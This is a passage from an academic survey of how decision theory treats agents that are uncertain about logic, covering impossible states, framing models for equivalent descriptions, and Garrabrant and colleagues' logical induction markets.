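Lipman proves that such a representation exists under fairly weak conditions. Given any information, numbers must be able to represent the agent's ranking of acts. The agent's responses must also fit an ordering of information in which a set of sentences A is at least as informative as a set B if the agent treats the two as equivalent or if adding B to A changes nothing. This ordering must be transitive, and it must rank A at least as high as B exactly when it ranks A at least as high as each sentence in B. The remaining condition is technical.

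Transitivity excludes a natural kind of limited reasoner, such as a computer that stops after a fixed number of steps. Suppose the computer can derive I′ from I, and I″ from I′, but runs out of steps before it can derive I″ from I. Then I is at least as informative to it as I′, and I′ is at least as informative as I″, but I is not at least as informative as I″. Lipman says explicitly that the theory rules out this kind of resource-bounded reasoning. The other requirement rules out an agent that can derive each of two facts from its information but can't derive both together.

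Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't fully determine the impossible states, and Lipman looks for simple assumptions about reasoning that would narrow them down. One is that the agent recognises every implication from one single sentence to another. We can then build all the impossible states from possible ones, by taking what several possible states agree on and then pooling several of these partial descriptions. For example, suppose p is true in one state and ¬p is true in another, with "p or ¬p" true in both. Keeping only what they agree on, "p or ¬p", gives a state where neither p nor ¬p is true. Pooling everything in both gives a state where p and ¬p are both true. This assumption doesn't help with sentences like F and G, because each implies the other. An agent that recognises all such implications responds to F and G in the same way, and can go wrong only when it has to combine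 several premises.

The construction can also represent preferences that have nothing to do with logical mistakes. Under the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's rules, states in which two acts have the same result shouldn't affect the choice between them. Lipman considers agents that recognise every equivalence but violate this principle. Their preferences don't fit expected utility on the possible states, but they can fit it once we add other states. So being able to represent an agent by adding states doesn't show that the agent was uncertain about logic.

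Lipman treats the impossible states as part of a description of the agent's preferences, like a utility function. The agent doesn't have to reason about them, so in his view it makes no sense to ask how an agent with limited reasoning handles such a complicated calculation. This is a fair answer for an economist who wants to describe behaviour, but someone building an agent needs to know how it should arrive at its preferences, and the theorem takes those preferences as given.

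### Sets of states that no sentence describes

Another approach is to put probabilities on possible and impossible states directly, without deriving either from preferences. Cozic advocated this way of modelling incoherent agents in *Impossible States at Work* (2006), according to Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*. Elliott shows that if every set of sentences, however inconsistent or incomplete, is the set of truths in some state, we can reproduce almost any beliefs. Suppose that someone is 90 per cent confident that it is raining, 60 per cent confident that it is not raining, and 20 per cent confident that it is raining and not raining. Four states are enough:

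| "It is raining" | "It is not raining" | "It is raining and not raining" | Probability |
|--|--|--|--|
| true | true | true | 0.2 |
| true | true | not true | 0.4 |
| true | not true | not true | 0.3 |
| not true | not true | not true | 0.1 |

Adding the probabilities of the rows in which each sentence is true gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The probabilities of the states obey all the usual rules, even though the person's beliefs are incoherent. Elliott complains that a model this flexible is just a complicated way of listing how confident someone is in each sentence.

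The more serious problem concerns sets of states. Ordinary probability theory assigns probabilities to the sets in a Boolean algebra, which contains the complement of each of its sets and the intersection of any two. With ordinary states, the sets of states where sentences are true form such an algebra, because ¬A is true in exactly the states where A isn't, and "A and B" is true in exactly the states where both are. With unrestricted impossible states, ¬A may be true alongside A, and "A and B" may be false where both A and B are true. No sentence is then true in exactly the states where A isn't, because every sentence is true alongside A in some state.

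For example, F and G have four truth assignments, which form 16 sets. The tests describe only two of these, the set where F is true and the set where G is true. With five tests there are 32 truth assignments and over four billion sets, of which the tests describe five. Elliott argues that people can express most of what they believe, at least in a rich enough language. So a model seems wrong if most of the beliefs it gives someone are about sets that no sentence describes.

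We could try to restrict the states so that sentences describe enough of the sets. Suppose that ¬A must be true exactly where A isn't. Then ¬¬A is true exactly where A is, so the agent must give a sentence and its double negation the same probability. Suppose also that "A and B" must be true exactly where A and B both are. Every state now obeys classical logic for "not" and "and", so the agent is never wrong about these and must be a very good logician. Blume and colleagues build all their tests from these two words, so in their model no impossible states would remain, and F and G would have the same value again. Elliott considers using other sentences in place of ¬A, such as ¬¬¬A, but the agent would then always recognise that six negations cancel and might not recognise that two do.

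We could instead give up the Boolean algebra and assign probabilities only to the sets of states that sentences describe. Elliott points out that this would undermine representation theorems like Jeffrey's, whose axioms become trivial or meaningless if no proposition is ever part of another. For example, the averaging rule covers only incompatible sentences, but if impossible states are unrestricted, any two sentences are both true in some state, so the rule never applies. We could count A and B as incompatible if the agent gives no probability to their being true together, but the rule would still need "A or B" to be true exactly where A is true or B is, and nothing guarantees this. Impossible states therefore suit Savage's theory, which uses sentences only to describe acts and information, much better than Jeffrey's, which also assigns value to sentences.

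### Replies to Elliott

A defender of impossible states might say that we have many beliefs we can't put into words. Elliott accepts that we may have a few, perhaps about the quality of an experience, but the model would make such beliefs the normal case. If "roses are red" expresses something I believe, what could I be thinking about the set of states where the sentence isn't true, other than that roses are not red?

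It seems better to say that the agent has no attitude to most of these sets. In List (2023), *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, a credence function may cover just a limited list of sentences and their negations. It is coherent if one could extend it to a full probability function, even if the agent has never considered the extra cases. If the agent is 65 per cent confident in F and 50 per cent confident in G, its probability for "F true and G false" could be anything from 0.15 to 0.50, and it doesn't need an opinion about which. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, likewise requires every state to settle the truth of each thing the agent has a degree of belief in, but doesn't require every set of states to correspond to something the agent can believe.

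List's version also partly answers the complaint that impossible states only record the agent's opinions. Its states are complete sets of sentences that the agent finds tenable, meaning roughly that it can't show them to be inconsistent. A sentence and its negation are never tenable together, and double negations cancel. So the agent's probabilities for A and ¬A must add up to 1, and if it recognises that A implies B, it can't be more confident in A than in B. The more logic the agent recognises, the more the model constrains its opinions.

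Pettigrew also has a better answer than Lipman's to which impossible states to include. Following Hacking, Pettigrew includes every state that the person hasn't yet ruled out by reasoning, experience or anything else. A logic student who meets the formula ((p → q) → p) → p may reasonably doubt it at first and grow more confident with each row of its truth table. Until the table is complete, the student hasn't ruled out every state in which the formula is false. On this view, choosing an option is irrational if another is better in every state the person hasn't ruled out. It isn't enough for the other to be better in every state that logic allows. So an agent that hasn't noticed the equivalence can reasonably accept the bookie's losing pair of bets on p and q.

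These replies work well for belief, but an agent that chooses among programs can't always do without opinions about the extra sets. Consider the program

if F then (if G then y else x) else y.

This program pays x only if F is true and G is false. No test in the example describes this set of states, but the program does, and an agent that may be offered the program needs to know what it is worth. One can write a program for any of the 16 sets by nesting tests in this way. This is a reasonable answer to Elliott as far as choice is concerned, because the agent can express every attitude that it needs. The drawback, as noted earlier, is that the agent must reason perfectly about "if … then … else".

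Elliott mostly prefers to keep the standard model, on the grounds that people may be closer to coherent than they look. That doesn't help with the person at Lipman's blackboard, who doesn't know the digit but hasn't made a mistake.

### Uncertainty or value

All these models explain a preference between equivalent sentences by saying that the agent thinks, or acts as if it thinks, that one might be true without the other. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, doubts that this explains even ordinary mistakes. Suppose a poor chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player knew how the opponent's bishop could move, and no step in an explanation of the mistake would have been new to them. It seems wrong to say that the player believed in an impossible situation where the move was safe, since it is unclear whether the bishop in that situation would be unable to move or its move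 would pose no threat. In Schwarz's view, the player had all the information but failed to put it together in time. On this view, we should study how agents store and retrieve information, and impossible states only reproduce the resulting behaviour.

Schwarz seems right about what happens in the player's head. But an agent often has to weigh its options and act before it has put together everything it knows. The person at the blackboard can sensibly say there is a one in ten chance that the box is empty. Impossible states are a reasonable way to represent such judgments, even if they don't explain where the judgments come from.

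Impossible states are much less suitable for representing an agent that knows two sentences are equivalent and prefers one anyway. They may seem able to represent this agent too, because the representation doesn't firmly separate probability from utility. Blume and colleagues let a primitive choice have different outcomes in different states, so prize x can be worth more in one state than in another. In the earlier example, "F without G" had probability 0.20, "G without F" had probability 0.05, and x was worth 1 in both. Suppose instead that each has probability 0.10, and that x is worth 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The products are still 0.20 and 0.05. If we make a matching adjustment for the leftover probability and change nothing else, every program keeps its value. We could therefore say that the agent thinks the two states equally likely and cares more about winning in the first.

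But on either reading, the agent must give some weight to states in which F and G differ, and we can test whether it does by offering it two side bets. One, like the program above, pays x only if F is true and G is false, and the other pays x only if G is true and F is false. The agent in the example values them at 0.20 and 0.05. An agent that has worked through the truth table knows that neither can pay x, so it should value both the same as y.

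If this informed agent still prefers the bet on F to the bet on G, it violates cancellation:

| State | Bet on F | Side bet on G without F | Bet on G | Side bet on F without G |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| F true, G true | x | y | x | y |
| F true, G false | x | y | y | x |
| F false, G true | y | x | x | y |
| F false, G false | y | y | y | y |

In every row, the two bets on the left yield the same prizes as the two on the right. An agent that prefers the bet on F to the bet on G must therefore prefer the side bet on F without G to the side bet on G without F. The informed agent is indifferent between the side bets because it thinks both are worthless. So no probabilities and utilities over these truth assignments can represent its preferences, even though the theory now allows every impossible state.

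The theory can represent this agent with ordinary atoms and no impossible states if winning x on a bet worded as F and winning x on a bet worded as G count as different primitive choices. But the agent then prefers one prize to another, as with the printed contracts earlier, and the equivalence condition allows this.

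## Distinguishing sentences by topic, question or partition

Impossible states can separate almost any two sentences, but they don't determine which sentences a theory should separate. Several theories keep only states that obey logic and add a list of cases, a topic, or a problem that the agent is trying to solve. Sentences that are true in exactly the same states can then differ in value, although "A or B" and "B or A" usually can't.

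### Lists of cases

Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, compare two health insurance contracts. Under one, the patient pays the first $500 for surgery and $100 for prenatal care. The other provides the same cover but lists the $500 charge twice, once for a laminotomy (a back operation) and once for other surgeries. Someone who has never heard of laminotomies might pay more for the longer contract.

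Ahn and Ergin treat the two lists as different objects of choice. The agent gives each event E a weight ν(E). When it reads a list of events E₁, …, Eₙ that covers every possibility, its probability for Eᵢ is

μ(Eᵢ) = ν(Eᵢ) / [ν(E₁) + … + ν(Eₙ)],

and it then calculates expected utility as usual. With only two events, this is the formula for judged probability in *Support Theory*, with ν in place of s. Ahn and Ergin extend it to lists of any length and derive the weights from preferences. If the weights of the parts always add up to the weight of the whole, the list makes no difference. Suppose instead that the weights are 2 for surgery, 1 for laminotomy, 2 for other surgeries and 8 for no surgery. Surgery then has a probability of 2/10 on the short list and 3/11 on the long one, so a policy paying $1,000 for any surgery is worth $200 or about $273.

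Giving every event a weight of 1 repeats a mistake by the mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who thought the chance of at least one head in two coin tosses was 2/3. He listed three cases: a head on the first toss, a tail and then a head, and two tails. If he had also considered a bet on a head followed by a tail, he would have had to split the first case in two, and equal weights on the four cases would have given the correct answer, 3/4.

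Each line of a list still stands for a set of ordinary states. The two licence conditions F and G therefore have the same weight, however hard it is to see that they are equivalent. Utilities don't depend on the wording either, so any difference in value comes from the probabilities.

When the agent compares two options, it has read both descriptions, so Ahn and Ergin have it use the shortest list that includes the distinctions in both. This can make its preferences cyclic. Suppose Arrow, Bramble and Comet are running a race, every event has a weight of 1, and the agent cares only about expected winnings. It can choose $4 in cash, a single ticket that pays $10 if Arrow wins, or a double ticket that pays $10 if Arrow wins and $1 if Bramble wins.

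| Comparison | Cases listed | Values | Choice |
|--|--|--|--|
| Single ticket or cash | Arrow, any other horse | $5.00 and $4.00 | Single ticket |
| Cash or double ticket | Arrow, Bramble, Comet | $4.00 and $3.67 | Cash |
| Double ticket or single ticket | Arrow, Bramble, Comet | $3.67 and $3.33 | Double ticket |

Ahn and Ergin prove that if the agent in this model can face every possible list and obeys the usual axioms within each one, then ruling out all cycles also rules out every framing effect of the list.

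The agent could instead value each option using only its own list. This would avoid cycles, but the agent would value the single ticket at $5 and the double ticket at $3.67, even though the double ticket pays at least as much whichever horse wins. UC Irvine's *Framing in Expected Utility and Ambiguity Models* (2015), which summarises work by the economist Kopylov, describes the same trade-off, in which lists that depend on one option violate monotonicity (the rule against preferring an option that is never better and sometimes worse) and lists that depend on a pair of options violate transitivity.

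Whether a trader can exploit the cycle repeatedly depends on why the list matters. If the double ticket reminds the agent that Bramble is running, the agent can't forget this again. It will value the single ticket at $3.33 from then on, take the $4 and stop trading. But a list might also work by making some cases more vivid. Ahn and Ergin cite an experiment in which people's estimates of the chance that Sunday would be the hottest day of the week depended on whether they thought of the other days separately, though they presumably hadn't forgotten those days. An effect like this can wear off, and then the cycle can start again.

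### Sentences the agent has considered

Awareness models represent which sentences an agent has in mind. *The Logic of Framing Effects* (Berto and Özgün, 2023) describes a version that Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed in 1987. The agent implicitly believes whatever is true in every state it considers possible. It explicitly believes only the implicit beliefs that are in its awareness set, which can be any set of sentences. An agent can therefore explicitly believe "A and B" without explicitly believing "B and A", or even A. In a stricter version, the agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of all the basic sentences in it. It then can't explicitly believe "A and B" without explicitly believing "B and A", and the same goes for F and G.

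We could apply this to desirability by giving an agent values only for sentences in its awareness set, and giving each sentence the value of the set of worlds where it is true. The agent might then value p at 5 and have no attitude to an equivalent sentence q. But it could never value p at 5 and q at 6, because both sentences would have the same value once it was aware of them. For the values to differ, something else has to change as the agent becomes aware of more, such as the probabilities in Ahn and Ergin's model.

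### Topics

Berto and Özgün think that neither missing concepts nor difficult logic can explain typical framing effects like the one in the cancer study. Physicians know what mortality is, and "90 per cent survive" is as easy to understand as "10 per cent die". But someone who reads about survival might not be thinking about death. So Berto and Özgün give each sentence a topic as well as a set of worlds. They don't define topics, but they assume that topics can combine and that one topic can be part of another. They also assume that "not", "and" and "or" add nothing to a topic, so "John is tall and handsome" and "John is tall or handsome" are both about John's height and looks.

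The agent's beliefs are stored in memory cells, each with a set of worlds O and a topic a. When a cell is in working memory, the agent actively believes φ if

φ is true in every world in O, and

the topic of φ is part of a.

The agent passively believes φ if it meets the same conditions for its long-term memory, which consists of all its cells taken together. So it can passively believe that 90 per cent survive if and only if 10 per cent die, while actively believing only the sentence about survival.

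This case lies between not knowing an equivalence and knowing it but still caring about the wording. The agent knows the equivalence but isn't thinking about it. Mentioning it brings both topics to mind, and the agent must then actively believe both sentences or neither, so asking the agent again would remove the difference even though it has learned nothing new.

If two equivalent sentences have the same topic, an agent can't believe one without believing the other. Sentences that contain the same basic sentences always have the same topic. F and G are both about the fee, the inspection and the exemption, so an agent thinking about all three believes both or neither. This suits Berto and Özgün, who want to explain framing among people who fully understand both sentences. But the model doesn't fit an agent that can't work out whether two long formulas are equivalent. If the formulas contain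 the same 80 variables, they have the same topic, and the model treats the agent as if it had already checked all 2⁸⁰ rows of the truth table.

### Intending to save one's teeth

In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) consider someone who knows that two sentences are equivalent but still treats them differently. A patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and has a 50 per cent chance of losing them with it. By agreeing to the treatment, he intends to save his teeth with a 50 per cent chance, but he doesn't intend to lose them with a 50 per cent chance, although he knows that the two are equivalent.

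Khaitovich and Özgün explain this by a control constraint, under which people can intend only what they believe they control. On this view, the patient can reduce the risk but can't do anything about the 50 per cent that remains. This explanation is less convincing than the example, because he could prevent a 50 per cent chance of loss by refusing treatment, which would raise the chance to 100 per cent. Another of their examples suggests that relevance matters more. A ticket clerk hands over the ticket numbered (2;13), knowing that this train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk controls which departure time the customer gets, but intends only to match the number the customer asked for.

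They argue against a theory that Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein published in 2023, which represents a decision problem as a partition Π of the possible worlds. Each cell is a complete solution. Someone deciding how to get to the station might have cells for going by bus, by tram and on foot, and "bus or tram" would be a partial solution. Every sentence also has a subject matter, which is another partition:

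sm(p) = {the worlds where p is true, the worlds where p is false} for a basic sentence p

sm(¬φ) = sm(φ)

sm(φ ∧ ψ) = sm(φ ∨ ψ) = the non-empty overlaps between cells of sm(φ) and cells of sm(ψ).

If p is true in every world or in none, sm(p) has only one cell. An agent intends φ if φ is true in every world where the agent's intentions succeed, and if every cell of sm(φ) is a cell of Π or a union of cells of Π.

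This theory distinguishes some logically equivalent sentences. If the agent is deciding only whether to bring about A, Π has two cells. The subject matter of "(A and B) or (A and not B)" has up to four cells, which Π is too coarse to distinguish, so the agent can intend A without intending the longer sentence.

The theory can't distinguish the two sentences in the teeth example, though. Let p be the basic sentence "he saves his teeth with a 50 per cent chance" and q the basic sentence "he loses his teeth with a 50 per cent chance". They are true in the same worlds, so sm(p) and sm(q) are the same partition. The theory therefore implies that, whatever Π is, the patient intends p exactly when he intends q. Dividing Π more finely wouldn't help, because p and q are true in the same worlds however the worlds are divided.

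Khaitovich and Özgün therefore treat decision problems as objects without internal structure. Their models have a set P of problems, an operation ⊕ that combines problems into larger ones, and a function s that assigns to each sentence the problems it helps to solve:

s(¬φ) = s(φ)

s(φ ∨ ψ) = s(φ) ∩ s(ψ)

s(φ ∧ ψ) = {a ⊕ b : a is in s(φ) and b is in s(ψ)}.

Problem a is part of problem b if a ⊕ b = b. In that case, a sentence that helps to solve a also helps to solve b. An agent intends φ if φ is true in every world where the agent's intentions succeed and the problem the agent faces is in s(φ).

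Khaitovich and Özgün need only one world, in which p and q are both true, to show that someone can intend one of two equivalent sentences without intending the other. Let a and b be two problems, neither of which is part of the other, and let c = a ⊕ b. Suppose that s(p) = {a, c} and s(q) = {b, c}. If p and q are the sentences about the teeth, a patient facing problem a intends p but not q, and a patient facing c intends both. Whoever builds the model has to decide that p helps with a and q doesn't, because the model doesn't explain the difference. Khaitovich and Özgün leave a formal account of control to future work.

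In this logic, intending something no longer implies intending everything that follows from it, or even everything equivalent to it. Five axioms about intention still hold. In the table, Iφ means the agent intends φ, □ means "necessarily", ⊤ is a trivial truth with no subject, and T(φ) is the conjunction of "p or not p" for every basic sentence p in φ.

| Axiom | Meaning |
|--|--|
| I⊤ | The agent always intends the trivial truth |
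| Iφ → I T(φ) | The agent intends only what bears on its problem |
| Iφ → ¬I¬φ | The agent never intends both a sentence and its negation |
| (Iφ ∧ Iψ) ↔ I(φ ∧ ψ) | Intending two things is the same as intending their conjunction |
| □(φ → ψ) → ((Iφ ∧ I T(ψ)) → Iψ) | The agent intends the necessary consequences that bear on its problem |

Together with the standard rules for classical logic and necessity, these axioms prove exactly the sentences that hold in all the models. If φ and ψ are equivalent and contain the same basic sentences, then T(φ) and T(ψ) are the same, so an agent that intends φ also intends ψ. It can't intend F without intending G, or p without intending not-not-p. It can intend one tautology without intending another, because it always intends ⊤ but intends "p or not p" only if p bears on its problem.

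### From intention to preference

Khaitovich and Özgün say that the control constraint applies to intention "and similar motivational attitudes". Preference doesn't seem similar in the right way, since people have preferences about things they can't control, such as the weather. Preferences also have to reflect things that intentions can leave out. Someone who goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled may foresee pain without intending it, but the pain still counts against going. Likewise, the patient who may lose his teeth knows that both sentences describe the result of one treatment, so he should be willing to pay the same for it under either description. Fisher made this objection to framed outcomes, and it applies here too.

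The rule for conjunctions doesn't carry over either. A diner might want the cake and want the ice cream, but not want both.

Relevance might carry over from intention to desirability, because an agent with a particular problem needs to value only the sentences that bear on it. But this would again leave some sentences without a value instead of assigning different values to equivalent sentences. If an agent keeps the probability axioms and the averaging rule, equivalent sentences can differ in value only if some tautologies do. Treating tautologies differently is harmless for intention, since not intending "p or not p" just means that p isn't at issue, but for desirability it would mean preferring one certainty to another because of its topic.

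### Descriptions without "not"

Another approach weakens the algebra of descriptions instead of adding anything to sets of worlds. Piermont and Pivato (2024), in *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences*, study choices between texts such as contracts and laws, which never describe an outcome completely. Their descriptions form a distributive lattice. Any two can be joined by "and" or "or", which obey familiar laws such as

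A ∧ (B ∨ C) = (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C),

but a description need not have a negation. It may make sense to talk about all apples without it making sense to talk about all non-apples.

They assume that the agent can rank all descriptions, and add two axioms: a more specific description is at least as good as a less specific one, and if A and A′ are both better than B, then so is "A or A′". They prove that a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a ranked set of outcomes such that A is at least as good as B if and only if every outcome fitting A is at least as good as some outcome fitting B. When worst outcomes exist, this means comparing the descriptions' worst outcomes. The outcomes are derived from the preferences, as Lipman's impossible states are, and the language need not be able to describe any of them individually.

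The agent can make decisions without probabilities but no longer follows Jeffrey's averaging rule. Instead, "A or B" is as good as the worse of A and B. This may be reasonable for a lawyer who expects the other side to exploit every loophole, but it also makes "I have a refreshing swim or I drown" no better than "I drown".

Whether two classically equivalent sentences count as the same description depends on the lattice. In a Boolean algebra, "A" and "(A and B) or (A and not B)" are the same description. In a Heyting algebra, which represents constructive logic, asserting "B or not B" requires establishing one of the two. The longer description is equivalent to "A and (B or not B)", which can be more specific than "A" and therefore better. For example, a contract to deliver a machine commits the seller to less than a contract to deliver it along with either a proof that it is safe or a proof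 that it isn't. A buyer who prefers the second contract is responding to the extra commitment rather than to the wording.

### Changing the rule instead of the objects

Chang (2026), in *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting*, explains framing without dividing sets of worlds any further. The example is Tversky and Kahneman's problem, in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain. The other has a one in three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to choose the certain programme when the options are described by how many people survive, and the gamble when they are described by how many die.

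According to Chang, people prefer 600 survivors to 200 and 200 to none under both wordings. The wording affects their lifting scheme, Chang's term for the rule they use to turn this ranking of worlds into a ranking of sets of worlds. With the survival wording, people compare the worst outcomes and prefer 200 survivors to none. With the death wording, they compare the best outcomes and prefer 600 survivors to 200.

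Chang proves that a change of scheme can't be reinterpreted as a change in how people rank worlds, as long as neither scheme changes the ranking of single worlds. In this example, someone who compared worst outcomes would choose the gamble only if they thought that saving nobody was at least as good as saving 200. However, the schemes use only the ranking of worlds, not their probabilities, so they would lead to the same choices even if the chance of saving everyone were one in a million. In a more realistic version, the wording would change how much weight people give to good and bad outcomes, but people would still take the odds into account.

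Under any one scheme, sentences that are true in the same worlds have the same rank. Someone who uses a single reasonable scheme to compare the two wordings side by side should therefore be indifferent between them. Ahn and Ergin's agent would also be indifferent, because it would combine the two lists into one. Both predictions fit the finding that people who see both wordings mostly give the same answer.

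Chang's explanation seems to suit the disease problem, and Ahn and Ergin's seems to suit the insurance example. Both wordings of the disease problem list the same possibilities with the same stated probabilities, so Ahn and Ergin's theory about lists doesn't explain why the choice changes. Naming laminotomies in an insurance contract changes neither its best nor its worst outcome, so Chang's comparison of extremes doesn't explain why anyone would pay more for the contract.

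### How fine the grain should be

The theories can be compared on two sentences from the lottery example, the short "I win" and the long "I win and travel, or I win and don't travel".

| Theory | What it adds or changes | Whether the sentences can come apart |
|--|--|--|
| Ahn and Ergin | A list of cases | Yes, if the list mentions travel separately |
| Awareness sets | The sentences the agent has considered | One can have a value while the other has none |
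| Berto and Özgün | Topics | The agent can actively believe the short one without the long one, but not the reverse |
| Khaitovich and Özgün | Problems the agent faces | The agent can intend the short one without the long one, but not the reverse |
| Piermont and Pivato | A weaker algebra | Not in classical logic; in constructive logic the long one can be better |
| Chang | A changeable lifting scheme | Only if the wording changes the scheme |

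Jeffrey's calculation needs the long sentence because it shows how the value of winning depends on travel. Someone who isn't thinking about travel can't make the calculation, so there is a good reason to distinguish the two sentences. That reason disappears once they think about travel. Ahn and Ergin's agent then puts travel on its list and uses the same list for both sentences, Berto and Özgün's agent has both topics in mind, and an agent that is aware of both sentences gives them the same value. In these models, the finer distinctions reflect how much the agent has considered rather than what it values.

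It therefore seems best for a decision rule to divide options as finely as the topics the agent has in mind allow, and no finer. If those topics involve n basic sentences, the finest division of an option has at most 2ⁿ cases. Using that division to set the option's value restores partition invariance among divisions built from those sentences, as long as the topics stay fixed. Adding a topic can still change an option's value, and whether it is worth adding depends on how much effort the extra thinking takes, as in Savage's example of the digit of π.

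## Valuing sentences while the logic is still being worked out

An agent's values can change when a new topic comes to mind, or when the agent works out more of the logic of topics it already had in mind. Most of the theories so far describe an agent at one moment, or compare it before and after it learns a single equivalence. But an agent that keeps computing will keep discovering equivalences, and it has to value sentences in the meantime. Logical induction is a well-developed account of how such an agent can form beliefs while it is still working out the logic, and Abram Demski has proposed extending it to value.

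### A daily market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market that opens every day. A share of φ pays $1 if φ is true, and its price on day n, Pₙ(φ), is between 0 and 1.

While the market runs, a deductive process adds newly proved sentences to a finite list each day. The list for day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. If the prices are good, a sentence that will eventually be proved should have a high price long before it appears on the list.

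A trader is a program that produces buy and sell orders each day to exploit mistakes in the prices. It is efficiently computable if the time it takes on day n is at most some fixed power of n. Its orders can depend on all prices through that day, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't cause a jump in an order. Continuity is required because of sentences such as "my price today is below 50 cents". If traders could buy this sentence at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, no price would balance the market. With continuous orders, there is always a price between those at which they buy and those at which they sell where they do neither.

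We value a trader's holdings on day n in every plausible world, meaning every assignment of true and false to sentences that obeys the rules for "not", "and" and "or" and makes everything on that day's list true. Many plausible worlds are impossible states, because they contradict arithmetic in ways that the deductive process hasn't ruled out yet. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

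Suppose, for example, that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is $0.50 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has never been down by more than $50, and from then on it gains $0.50 a day for certain. So this market isn't a logical inductor. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and a share of φ costs $0.20 and a share of ψ $0.30. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, these shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

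Garrabrant and colleagues prove that computable logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm goes through all the efficiently computable traders in order, adding one each day. It makes copies of each trader with loss limits of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and combines them into one large trader, in which the copy of trader k with limit b has weight 2^(−k−b). It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world, which a fixed-point theorem guarantees exist because orders are continuous. The large trader's gains over all days therefore add up to less than $1. If a small trader could gain without limit, the large one could too, because the other copies' weighted losses total at most $2. The limit on the large trader's gains therefore means that no small trader can gain without limit.

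### Prices of equivalent sentences

The deductive process doesn't have to prove some equivalences, because they already hold in every plausible world. Suppose φ costs $0.50 and ¬¬φ costs $0.70. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one, trading a number of shares of each equal to the price gap. Here it buys 0.2 shares for $0.10, sells 0.2 shares for $0.14, and keeps $0.04 whether or not φ is true. In general, it earns the square of the gap each day without risk. In a logical inductor, the squares of the daily gaps must therefore add up to a finite total, so the gap must shrink to zero. The price gap between the licence conditions F and G must also shrink to zero, because they are equivalent by the rules for "not" and "and".

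Other equivalences require a proof. Imagine two slow programs that always give the same answer, either 0 or 1. Suppose the theory can't prove this in general, and can only confirm it for one input at a time by running both programs. Let pₙ be "the first program outputs 1 on input n", and let qₙ be the same sentence about the second program. It takes almost no time to write these sentences down, even if running the programs on input n would take far longer than n days. A theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call affine provability induction then implies that

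Pₙ(pₙ) − Pₙ(qₙ) → 0 as n → ∞.

The two prices have to be close to each other by day n, which may be long before the deductive process can confirm that the programs agree on input n. Both can still be far from the truth, for example $0.30 when the programs output 1.

To see roughly why, suppose the gap exceeded $0.05 on infinitely many days. A trader could wait for such a day, buy the cheaper sentence, sell the more expensive one, and hold both until the deductive process had run the programs on that input. The trader would then be guaranteed a gain of at least $0.05 and could start again with a new pair. With only one pair open at a time, it would never risk more than about $1, but its total gains would grow without limit. The full proof uses a continuous version of this strategy.

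### No deadline for any particular pair

This guarantee covers the sequence of prices as a whole and doesn't constrain the prices on any one day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. We could set every price to zero on day 23, or on each of the first million days. Likewise, the squares of the daily gaps between the prices of φ and ¬¬φ must have a finite total, but that total can be any size. If it is a million, a gap of $0.20 could last for 25 million days.

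We also can't calculate in advance when a gap will close. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem, a day after which its price will stay close to 1. Their argument extends to equivalent pairs. Suppose a program could calculate, for any two provably equivalent sentences and any margin, a day after which their prices always differ by less than that margin. Apply it to a sentence φ and a simple tautology. If φ is a theorem, the two are provably equivalent, so the bound holds. If φ isn't a theorem, its price settles below 1 while the tautology's price approaches 1, so for some small margin the bound eventually fails. By searching for a proof of φ and a failure of the bound at the same time, we could find out whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no algorithm can do for a theory with enough arithmetic to describe computer programs.

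The criterion therefore doesn't reliably protect an agent that trades for a limited time. Running the algorithm isn't realistic either, because it finds each day's prices by trying one list after another. Garrabrant and colleagues say they don't intend logical inductors for practical use, and compare them with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run but which has inspired practical methods.

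### Quantities the agent hasn't worked out

Sentences are only true or false, but outcomes can be better or worse by degrees. To cover quantities, Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable, which is a formula that provably has exactly one number as its value. "A tenth of the 100!-th digit of π" is an example. For a variable X between 0 and 1, the market's expectation on day n is

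Eₙ(X) = [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n−1)/n)] / n.

With ten steps and equal confidence in all ten digits, the terms for the digit of π are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on down to 0. They add up to 4.5, so the expectation is 0.45, a tenth of the average digit. The seemingly more natural method of multiplying each possible value by its price and adding up the results could give an answer greater than 1 if the market's prices didn't yet reflect that X has only one value.

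These expectations converge over time and behave much like ordinary expectations. Suppose an efficient program generates two sequences of variables, and the theory proves for each n that the nth variables in both have the same value. Then the gap between their expectations on day n shrinks to zero as n grows.

The theory must prove that X has exactly one value, but it doesn't have to prove which one. "1 if this program ever halts, and 0 otherwise" is a logically uncertain variable even if nobody can prove that the program runs forever. This is useful for agents that care about something no program can check.

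### Demski's case against utility functions

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) criticises a view he calls reductive utility. It combines three assumptions: possible worlds are complete physical configurations of the universe, utility is a function of these worlds, and a program can compute that function.

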